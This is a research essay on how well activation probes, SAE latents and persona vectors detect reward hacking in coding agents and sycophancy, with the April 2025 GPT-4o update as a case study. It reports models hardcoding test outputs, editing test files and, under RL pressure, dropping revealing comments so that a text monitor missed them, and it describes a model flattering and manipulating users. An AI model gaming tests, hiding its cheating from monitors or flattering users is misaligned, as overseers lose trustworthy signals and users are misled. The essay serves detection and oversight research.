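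Most of the signal in the activations is probably a representation of the code itself. The detector that re-reads the final files gives them back to Qwen3-8B in a separate pass, without the later turns in which the model had revised its work. It did better than the detector that ran while the model was writing. A probe from earlier research, which shows the model the files and reads its activations after the exchange "Did you respond truthfully?" and "Yes", also reached 0.993. If the activations during writing held important information about the model's plans that never reached the files, one might have expected the detector that ran during writing to do better.

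Some of the detector's signal may come from comments. On read-only tests, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, perhaps because the prompt gave the model no reason to hide it. But the detector does not depend entirely on such words. In a later experiment on 2,132 solutions without words such as "hardcode", "expected" or "placeholder", of which 233 were hacks, a closely related activation detector still had an AUROC of 0.980.

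The later experiment also shows that activations can be more robust than text. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning, penalising it whenever a word-frequency classifier flagged its code. The model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing the comments. On the model's passing solutions, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The activation detector, which was not used in this training, flagged 96% of the hacks that the word-frequency classifier now missed. Static features also remained fairly effective, since removing a comment does not remove a hardcoded answer. A classifier using only the seven features of the solution scored 89% of the hacks above 0.5, but also 17% of honest solutions.

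With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the static features alone performed best. The researchers tested this model only with editable tests, where nearly all its hacks were changes to the test file. The static features reached an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.920 for the main activation detector and 0.942 for a single yes-or-no check of whether the test file had changed. Adding activations to the static features lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.987.

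In a small experiment with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, a probe for reward hacking added little to a simple check of the output. The experimenter trained the model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer, and printed that answer in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint. A probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint caught every case. Just before the model began to answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance. When the experimenter changed the checker to require written steps, so that copying the hint alone earned no reward, the model learned to calculate instead of faking the steps. The experiment covered only one tiny model on a toy task, but its results are consistent with the worry that the hacks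 models learn most easily are also the easiest to see.

Activations might still give an earlier warning than the finished code. The main activation detector in *hacktrace* had an AUROC of 0.917 halfway through the final turn and 0.949 three quarters of the way through. However, the researchers did not run a text classifier on the same unfinished code, so activations may have no advantage here either. The model's earlier turns, which could already contain the hack, also remained in its context. And because the study measures how far through the turn the model is, it does not show whether the detector flagged the hack before the model started to cheat.

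### Detectors trained on successful hacks

Training a detector only on hacks that worked produced very poor results on editable tests, although a developer might prefer this approach because those hacks are the clearest cases.

| Detector | Trained and scored on attempts | Trained and scored on successes | Trained on successes, scored on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while writing | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
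| Activations while re-reading | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.133 |
| 22 static features | 0.991 | 0.833 | 0.246 |

Detectors trained on successful hacks recognised other successful hacks, but their AUROCs on attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector tends to score hacks lower than honest work.

The training labels explain much of this. The training data contained 11,003 attempted hacks on editable tests, of which only 294 succeeded. The other 10,709 were labeled negative under the outcome definition, as were the honest runs. A detector trained on those labels learns that a tampered test file usually indicates a benign run.

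Another possible explanation was that the detectors may have seen too few examples of test tampering, since nearly all the successful hacks in the training data came from the read-only setting. To check this, the researchers trained new detectors on editable tests only, with 294 positive examples for each label. The activation detector trained on attempts reached an AUROC of 0.94 on attempts, and the one trained on successes reached 0.44. The detector trained on successes could separate successful hacks from honest solutions that passed (0.85), but not failed hacks from honest failures (0.47).

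Leaving failed hacks out of the training data, instead of labelling them negative, raised the overall figure only to 0.51, so wrong labels cannot be the only cause. A probe trained only to predict whether the code would pass also ranked attempted hacks below honest runs, with an AUROC of 0.35. Detectors trained on successes may partly learn to recognise passing code, though the researchers do not think this fully explains the reversal.

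The effect was much weaker on read-only tests, where about four in five attempts succeeded and the two labels mostly agreed. The main activation detector scored 0.997 on these tests with either label. But the reversal appeared again with Llama-3.1-8B, where detectors trained on successes scored between 0.45 and 0.70 on attempts. The figures for successful hacks on editable tests are less certain, because the test set contained only 333 such hacks and 80% of them came from three problems.

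Anyone testing a detector on natural hacks needs to know how its builders defined a hack. MALT, for example, counts attempts whether or not they succeed. A detector trained on successful exploits could fail on MALT because the definitions differ, even if the hacks were otherwise similar to its training data.

### What happened under a neutral prompt

An appendix to *hacktrace* reports a test that comes much closer to natural failures. The researchers removed the sentences that permitted cheating from the read-only prompt and told the model only that its goal was to make the tests pass. They collected 4,000 trajectories on the 125 read-only test problems, and GPT-5.4 judged every one. The share containing hacks fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 trajectories.

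The researchers then ran six activation detectors on these trajectories. They had trained the detectors on licensed hacks, and they changed neither the detectors nor the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the main test set.

| | Read-only tests | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 4,000 | 3,040 |
| Hacks | 37 (0.9%) | 593 (19.5%) |
| Sensitivity, main activation detector | 73% | 82% |
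| Sensitivity, range over six detectors | 70–86% | 76–96% |
| False-positive rate, main activation detector | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| False-positive rate, range over six detectors | 0.1–0.4% | 1.5–3.0% |

On read-only tests, the main activation detector caught 27 of the 37 hacks and flagged only about 4 of the 3,963 honest runs, so most of its flags were correct even though hacks were rare. The detectors had learned something more general than the wording of the licence.

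Sensitivity was lower than the 92% on the main test set, though. At a stricter threshold, which gave 0.1% false positives on the main test set, the main detector caught only 46% of the hacks. Its AUROC within problems was still 0.978, so that figure alone would barely have shown the decline. The hacks may have been harder to detect. Twenty-eight of the 37 treated particular inputs as special cases and only 9 hardcoded the outputs, whereas hardcoding had been the more common method under the licence.

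The estimate is also imprecise. If the 37 hacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 27/37 would run from about 57% to 85%, but they came from only 10 problems, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers treat the result as evidence that the detectors neither fail outright nor flag too much, not as a precise estimate of accuracy.

The setting with editable tests is less informative about natural failures. The researchers removed only the phrase "by any means necessary", and the model cheated about as often as before. The prompt still said that passing was the model's only goal and that it could edit both files, so many people would say it still had permission. The detectors also flagged up to 3.0% of honest runs, well above the intended 1%. This is more likely because the single threshold was too easy to exceed with editable tests and too hard to exceed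 with read-only ones than because of the new prompt, since honest runs had almost the same scores under the old one. Developers who move a detector to a new kind of task should expect similar shifts in the false-positive rate.

Even the read-only result tests only a change of prompt, with the same model, type of problem, tools and labelling procedure. A change in the type of hack can reduce detector performance more. When the researchers trained detectors only on trajectories with editable tests, one design had an AUROC of 0.990 on new problems of the same kind but 0.671 on read-only tests, where cheating takes a different form. The main detector scored 0.959 on the read-only tests. The researchers conclude that a monitor has to be trained on the kinds of cheating it is meant to catch, which is hard to do for hacks that nobody has seen yet.

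The appendix does not report how the static code features performed on either set of neutral trajectories, so it provides no evidence that activations detect hacks better than those features when the model has not been given permission to hack.

### Labels that name the model and not the act

A different design avoids judging individual hacks during training. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained a benign version of each on ordinary instructions and answers, and a hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is scored. These failures are constructed, and they occur in single answers to everyday requests, not in the work of a coding agent.

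The researchers trained SAEs with 8,000 latents on activations from both versions, at each of the last four layers. They then trained a linear classifier on the latents to predict which version had produced a given token. The monitor scores an answer by averaging these predictions over all tokens and layers, and flags it if the score is at least 0.5.

The test used further versions of the models, trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data in which hacks made up 5%, 10%, 50% or 90%. The monitor had not been trained on activations from these versions. Its average score rose with the share of hacks, most steadily for Llama and Falcon. This shows that the score reflects how much of the hacking data a model has absorbed, which could be useful for auditing a whole model.

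During training, all answers from the hacking version carried the label "hack", including any honest ones. The two datasets surely differ in style, subject and length as well as in honesty, and a classifier can use any of these differences to tell the versions apart. Telling them apart therefore does not show that the monitor can recognise a hack.

Wilhelm and colleagues did compare the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of individual answers. They report the F1 score:

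F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of hacks flagged, FP the number of benign answers flagged, and FN the number of hacks missed. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixed versions and from 0.78 to 0.96 on the fully hacking ones.

A monitor that detects only which model wrote an answer could also get a high F1 score. If a version gives 100 answers, of which 82 are hacks, and the monitor flags all 100, then TP is 82, FP is 18 and FN is 0, so F1 is 164/182, or 0.90. But the monitor's false-positive rate is 100%, and it has not distinguished any hacks from honest answers. Ruling this out requires the number of answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks for each version, which the paper does not give. A more direct test would calculate AUROC within each fine-tuned version, comparing its hacks only with its own honest answers, much as *hacktrace* compares attempts within each problem.

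### Looking for tests on unprompted hacks

In a brief search of preprints, only *hacktrace* reported a detector's sensitivity on hacks that no prompt requested or permitted. The search found no study that ran a probe or an SAE on the unprompted hacks in MALT. Studies of either kind may exist elsewhere. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the sensitivity of its monitoring probes alone.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models by reinforcement learning on faulty tests with three loopholes. The models saw only the problem statement, which did not mention the tests or the loopholes. In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, hacks became frequent after about 164 training steps and eventually made up about 65% of solutions. The researchers also had a complete set of tests, so they could automatically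 label a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the faulty tests and less than 10% of the complete ones.

However, they built their activation measures for a different purpose. They showed the model a fixed set of finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and what loophole it might exploit. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers then found directions in the activations that predicted a high score, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. A high score means that the model can explain the hack when asked, not that it is hacking. The researchers state that they did not aim to classify hacks.

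The directions seem to play some part in hacking. When Beigi and colleagues removed all three from the activations, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, while accuracy on ordinary coding barely changed. They also report that the signals appeared between steps 22 and 96, long before hacking became frequent. But they computed the directions from the model at step 200 and applied them to earlier versions, so a developer watching the run at step 96 would not have had them. A test of early warning would need to take the directions from one training run and apply them to another.

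Collecting unprompted hacks from open models can also be hard. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce them with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of loophole. During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions that the faulty tests happened to accept.

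The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of hacks and tested them on types of loophole not in those examples. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new loopholes and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. EleutherAI planned to test probes on this system but had not reported results. The failures are also partly constructed, even when the prompt is neutral, because the models were fine-tuned on hacks.

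How hard it is to produce reward hacks depends heavily on the model and the training set-up, as the high hacking rate in Beigi and colleagues' experiment shows. Researchers who use transcripts from evaluations such as MALT don't need to produce hacks themselves, but outsiders can replay the transcripts through the original model only if its weights are public.

The neutral prompt in *hacktrace* suggests a slower but simpler method: run an open model many times and wait for hacks to occur. Collecting 100 hacks would take about 10,800 trajectories at the observed rate of 37 in 4,000, far fewer than the researchers collected for their main dataset. The set should cover many more than 10 problems, since repeated hacks on one problem add little. A useful first result would take even less work. The 22 static features take about a millisecond to compute and score for each trajectory, and running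 them on the 4,000 neutral trajectories would show whether activations caught any unlicensed hacks that a simple check of the code would have missed.

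## The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update as a test case

The best-known natural case of sycophancy is a single update to a single model. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered and validated users far more than the company had intended. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update could serve as a test of whether an interpretability detector could have raised an alarm before the launch. It would be hard to learn much from that test, because it contains one failure and only a few earlier updates to compare it with, whereas a coding agent can produce hundreds of reward hacks on one problem.

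### The rollout and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. A full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" to the chatbot and got a reply that the idea had potential.

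The failure occurred naturally, from an update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

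Most of the checks before launch favoured the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A/B tests may even favour sycophantic models. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to say they would use it again.

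OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so the only warning came from people. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and the company launched it anyway. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If the employees are right, someone at OpenAI had named the problem before launch, so building a detector for it would not have required much foresight.

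### An audit with five controls

A retrospective audit would compare the candidate model, HH, with the version it replaced, a March update known internally as GG. The validator would run both on the same prompts, score their responses with a frozen detector, and calculate how much the average score rose from GG to HH. The audit would raise an alarm if the increase exceeded a threshold set in advance. To find out how often the detector raises false alarms, the validator would repeat the procedure for the five earlier updates listed in OpenAI's release notes.

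| Update to GPT-4o | How OpenAI described it at the time | Role in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users tend to prefer | Control |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory | Control |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural and tailored writing | Control |
| 29 January 2025 | Newer knowledge, better at science, more emojis | Control |
| 27 March 2025 | More intuitive, creative and collaborative | Doubtful control |
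| 25 April 2025 | Better at saving memories and solving problems, more proactive | Failure |

OpenAI counted five major updates since the model's launch. If that number excludes April, there are six updates in total, and a detector unrelated to sycophancy would be equally likely to show its largest rise on any of them, so April would come first one time in six. If the number includes April, there are only four controls and the chance is one in five. Reducing the chance to 5% would take 19 controls, or about three years of updates at this pace. At one in six, a search through a dictionary of 2 million latents would find about 333,000 with their largest rise in April by chance.

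A miss would be somewhat more informative than a hit. Suppose a good detector would rank the April update first 90% of the time, and a useless one would do so one time in six. A hit then multiplies the odds that the detector is good by 0.9 ÷ (1/6) = 5.4, while a miss divides them by (5/6) ÷ 0.1, or about 8.

Collecting more chats doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the estimate for each version more precise but doesn't show how much harmless updates change the model. In an invented example, a latent for praise is active in 4.0% of 10,000 responses from the March version and 4.6% of 10,000 from the April version. The difference is about twice its standard error, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain it. But if the five earlier, harmless updates changed the same figure by +0.3, −0.8, +0.9, −0.2 and +0.5 percentage points, April's +0.6 is only the second-largest rise of the six.

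The March update is a doubtful control because it was probably sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. An audit that compares April only with March would therefore start from a raised baseline and could understate the problem. Counting March as a second failure would make the test harder to pass by luck, since a detector that ranked the updates at random would place these two above the other four only one time in 15. But the validator has to decide whether to count March as a failure before seeing the scores.

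It would be better to rank the versions by sycophancy than to divide them into good and bad ones. There are seven versions, counting the original release of May 2024. A validator could measure how sycophantic each one is with a behavioural test, then check whether the detector puts them in the same order. A detector that ordered them at random would match the exact order once in 7! = 5,040 attempts on average, so a ranking provides much stronger evidence than binary labels from the same few models. This calculation fails if the versions became steadily more sycophantic over time, because any latent that also rose steadily, such as one for emojis, would match the order. Comparing the changes between versions instead of their levels would reduce this risk.

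OpenAI may also have unreleased models that could serve as controls. For the April update, its engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful for A/B testing. OpenAI also says that it often tests individual training changes separately before combining them. If it kept those versions, it could compare the detector's scores on models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal, and check whether the score rises when the changes are combined, as it should if the company's explanation is right. These models would differ less in other respects than updates released months apart. However, they all come from one episode, and they would need behavioural labels because an unreleased version isn't necessarily benign.

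Even with good labels, the threshold is partly a judgement about how much sycophancy is acceptable, because no version scores zero. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that in most of the model families it measured, sycophancy was present before post-training, and that later stages could increase or reduce it. One workable rule is to raise an alarm when a candidate increases the score more than every earlier update did. With five earlier updates, a harmless sixth would set off the alarm one time in six, which a company might tolerate if an alarm only led to a closer look.

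Outsiders cannot run any version of this audit. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, and Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that at launch the April version was available only in ChatGPT, not to developers. Text from later versions is also hard to obtain. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that in February 2026 OpenAI removed the developer version that followed ChatGPT's updates, and that the most recent fixed snapshot dates from November 2024. An outside researcher could instead train an open model several times, varying how strongly training rewards user approval. That would provide as many updates as the budget allows, but the failures would be constructed.

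### What the detector would have looked for

Validators now know to look for sycophancy in this update, but hindsight is a less serious problem here because the concept was already familiar in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace warnings about "sycophant models" to a researcher in 2021. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. A validator can therefore reasonably assume that a list of concepts written before the launch could have included sycophancy.

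It is less clear that the list would have described the right behaviour. To find sycophancy in activations, *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines it as emphasising praise and agreement and telling users what they want to hear. This definition covers the cereal cafe but fits less well with urging someone to act on impulse. A detector built on it might have caught the flattery and missed the behaviour that worried OpenAI most, which involved mental health and risky decisions. The validator should use a definition written before 24 April 2025 and report results separately for each kind of behaviour.

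Choosing latents by their descriptions has a similar weakness. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) searched Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, for the word "sycophantic" and kept the 50 best matches for each of three open models. A search like this could have been done in advance and is easy to freeze. But it would miss latents like the "provocative" one in OpenAI's study of undesirable validation, because that latent's description mentioned only political argument.

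The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of latents, because most everyday questions give a model little opportunity to flatter anyone. A model's predecessor can help find prompts that do. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* listed the fifth of its questions on which a finished model's answer flips most when the user states an opposing opinion. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, 90% of the questions picked out using the model's own previous training stage were on that list. The figure was 50% using a sibling model trained from the same base, and would be about 20% for questions picked at random. An auditor in April 2025 could have used the March version of GPT-4o to find revealing prompts without knowing anything about the new one.

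Short test questions would still have left gaps, because OpenAI found that stored memories about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Conversations from the A/B test would have been better material because they came from real users before the full launch. OpenAI could also have compared them with conversations with the old version over the same days.

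### OpenAI's latent attribution

The closest published work to such an audit is Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study of a model that sometimes inappropriately validated a simulated user's beliefs. They do not identify the model as the April update. Even if it were that update, the study would not be a test of early warning, because they started from responses already judged undesirable. The study does show how to find latents that help cause a behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

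They took prompts to which the model sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, and sampled 148 pairs of completions, one undesirable and one appropriate, from the same prompts. For each latent they then asked how much it had contributed to the undesirable completion. The direct way to find out is to remove the latent and see what happens. Let a_t be the model's activation at prompt token t in a middle layer, d_i the direction of latent i, and ā the average activation over many prompts. Let L be the log-loss of the completion, which rises as the completion becomes less probable. Replacing the latent's value at that token with its average changes the loss by

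ΔL = L(with a_t·d_i replaced by ā·d_i) − L(unchanged)

A large positive ΔL means that the completion would have been less likely without the latent. But calculating it takes a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too expensive with 2 million of them. Attribution replaces the calculation with an estimate. The gradient g_t describes how the loss responds to small changes in the activation, and a single backward pass through the model gives it for all latents at once. Multiplying the slope along the latent's direction by the distance the latent would move gives

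δ = −(g_t·d_i) × ((a_t − ā)·d_i)

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant over that distance. The researchers average δ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the result for the appropriate completion from the result for the undesirable one, and average these differences over all pairs.

Suppose a latent is 3 units more active than average at some token. The slope is −0.2 for the undesirable completion, so δ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. For the appropriate one, the slope is +0.1, so δ = −0.1 × 3 = −0.3, and the difference is 0.9. If L is minus the log-probability of the whole completion, removing the latent at that token would cut the odds of the undesirable completion relative to the appropriate one by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5.

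The model reads the same prompt before writing either completion, so a_t is identical and only the slopes differ. A latent can therefore score highly only if it is already unusually active or inactive on the prompt. Latents that become active once the model starts to flatter the user will not appear on the list, although they might be useful for monitoring.

Because attribution is an approximation, Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering. They suppressed each latent in the misbehaving model to see whether the undesirable validation decreased, and amplified it in a well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. Steering many of these latents reduced or induced the behaviour. For comparison, they also steered the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. Fewer of these changed the behaviour, and their average effect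 was smaller.

They had also applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, which had become misaligned in ways unrelated to health. This time they used 35 pairs. The latent they named "provocative" ranked first in both studies. They report that amplifying it had the largest effects of any latent tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt".

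The most interesting result for validating a detector is that the provocative latent tops both lists. The health study used no examples of sycophancy, so a researcher could have chosen the latent from that study and then tested it, unchanged, on the validating model. One latent in 2 million is unlikely to top both lists by chance. But attribution may simply favour latents that are active on many prompts and push towards any unusual kind of response. Running attribution on pairs that differ in something harmless, such as formality, would show whether the provocative latent comes first there too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their steering results with those of random latents but do not report such a control.

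They also do not report how active the latent is in ordinary conversations, or whether its average activation is higher in the validating model than in its predecessor. An auditor needs both figures because amplifying a latent can make a model much more sycophantic even if the latent's activation barely changes during an update that causes sycophancy through a different mechanism.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

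An earlier OpenAI study made the comparison the audit needs, but on failures the researchers had deliberately induced. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations, recorded each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

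The strongest of these was a latent the researchers called "toxic persona", which is typically active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its rise after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from those trained on good advice. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had ranked the latents by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice come closer to a fair test because they were not used in the ranking, but their training data covered the same fields.

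In another experiment, more relevant to early warning, they mixed good and bad data in different proportions. The behavioural evaluation showed clear misalignment only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active at 5%, including in cases where the evaluation score was still 0%. It also became more active in a model trained to hack rewards on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same evaluation. If a latent behaved this way in ordinary updates, it could warn of problems that a behavioural test would miss. However, their evaluation used 44 prompts and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a more sensitive one might have caught the change earlier.

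These methods would probably work less well on the April update, which changed many things at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect a simple comparison of activations to find even fewer causally relevant latents after broader training. In the April update, latents for recent events or scientific notation could easily have risen more than any latent for flattery.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find the relevant latents without using the evaluation that reveals the misbehaviour. They ranked latents by how much they rose on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters still appeared in the top 100. An auditor who read that list might have noticed them without looking for anything in particular. But the researchers don't know how to then confirm that a latent causes misbehaviour when nobody knows what the misbehaviour is.

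OpenAI could try all this on the seven GPT-4o versions with little extra work, if it still has them. The SAE exists, and the researchers had already applied it to many fine-tuned variants of the model. The toxic persona and provocative latents were both published after the rollback, so testing them would not show what the company could have detected in April 2025. But the toxic persona latent was chosen without any sycophancy data, so OpenAI could freeze it now and fairly test whether a latent found in one kind of failure detects another.

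### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and sycophancy was one of their traits. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), an automated pipeline generates contrasting responses from a description of the trait and filters them, and the difference in the model's activations gives the vector. Researchers can project new activations onto the vector to get a score, or use the vector to steer the model. The method suits a frozen audit because the builder needs only a definition of the trait, not an example of the failure.

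The vector also has to represent the same trait from one version of a model to the next. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from pretraining checkpoints and added them to a finished open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO. A sycophancy vector from a checkpoint trained on only about 38 billion tokens still raised the finished model's sycophancy by 4.81 points on a judge's scale. If a direction survives that much further training, it will probably survive an update of the size OpenAI released in April. But this result is about steering, and a direction can still steer a model after it stops measuring the trait well.

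Kelkar and colleagues' own experiment suggests why a single direction might not be enough. They worked with two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Before steering, the models chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 59.7% and 84% of the time. The researchers built a purpose-made sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, and compared it with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. They measured sycophancy as

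log p(answer that matches the user's opinion) − log p(the other answer)

On average, the vectors for the three critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-made vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. Yet they pointed in almost entirely different directions from it, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value (1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones). If several unrelated directions can reduce sycophancy, an update may be able to increase it along several too, and a detector that measures only one could miss the change.

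Random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the random vectors' average effect. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers steered towards them, but in Qwen when they steered away from them. A validator therefore cannot assume that a direction that works in an open model would have the same meaning in GPT-4o.

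The April audit would test how a persona vector's score changes when a company updates a deployed model, which neither study measured. Chen and colleagues' method could supply the detector, but the only models to run it on belong to OpenAI.

### Whether a behavioural test would have been enough

Many critics of OpenAI concluded that the company should have tested for sycophancy by asking the model questions and reading the answers. Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022. Thacker (2025) published another in *Introducing the Glazing Score* on 30 April 2025, days after the rollout, to test whether models validate obviously irrational beliefs. Users had noticed the problem without any test. An activation detector can add little when a failure is this visible in the text.

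Research on open models mostly supports the critics. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared activation probes with a simple classifier that only counts words in the response. The word counter had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 on Gemma-3-12B, within 0.03 of the probes, and 0.84 to 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.03 to 0.08 below them. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which studied reasoning models, probes outperformed text baselines by 15.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text baselines outperformed probes by 8.7% on Falcon-H1R. Activations seem to help with some models and not others, and a word counter is a weak baseline. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses a stronger one, comparing its SAE-based detector with Gemini 2.5 models that read the text using detailed definitions and examples of sycophancy.

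Most detectors share the weakness usually raised against behavioural tests, which is that they are no help if nobody runs them. OpenAI had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the deployment process. A sycophancy probe or persona vector likewise helps only if somebody has thought of sycophancy, built the detector and added it to the launch checks. A company that did all this could have written a set of test questions with less effort.

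Another signal probably wouldn't have changed the decision either. OpenAI's testers had already raised concerns, and the company overruled them because the evaluations and A/B tests looked good. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, asks what sycophancy tests would have shown even if OpenAI had run them. A modest rise in an unfamiliar activation score would have been easier to dismiss than a colleague's complaint that the model was too eager to please. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is qualitative, so it might now take a detector's warning more seriously.

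The best case for interpretability is a search that doesn't require anyone to name the failure first, such as Wang and colleagues' ranking of the features that became more active during training. But a text-based method can do this too. A language model could list the differences between pairs of responses from the old and new versions, and it might well have put flattery near the top.

OpenAI could compare the two approaches directly. One reader would get the 100 latents that rose most in each of the six updates, and another would get pairs of responses from before and after each update. The updates would be unlabeled, and each reader would have to say which one it would have stopped and why. Human readers would now expect to find sycophancy somewhere in the set, so the readers should be language models whose training data ended before April 2025. A reader guessing at random would pick the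 April update one time in six, but would be much less likely to also give the correct reason.

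## Judging whether known failures resemble the ones a detector must catch

Users noticed the April 2025 GPT-4o update's flattery within days, which is why the episode is on record. Developers most want a detector for failures that users and testers would not notice. A detector's sensitivity on documented failures predicts its sensitivity on hidden ones only if the two groups are about equally hard to detect. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have studied this problem for almost fifty years and measured how much it can inflate a test's apparent accuracy.

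### Spectrum bias in medical tests

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients, a problem medical researchers now call spectrum bias. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which both raised early hopes and then disappointed.

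*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how this effect arises. Many diseases lie on a continuum and every test has some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people close to the cut-off. For example, a pregnancy test would seem to perform better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because the clinic's visitors are mostly women who are definitely pregnant and friends or relatives who are very probably not, while the community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

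Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, researchers compare 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and measure a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. In another, researchers try the same test on the general population and get 72% and 8%. Suppose one in ten of a family doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat has a bacterial infection. A positive result would then be right 78% of the time by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. A validator who compares notorious reward hacks with ordinary chats repeats the first study's design.

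To measure the inflation, researchers use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [false-positive rate / (1 − false-positive rate)]

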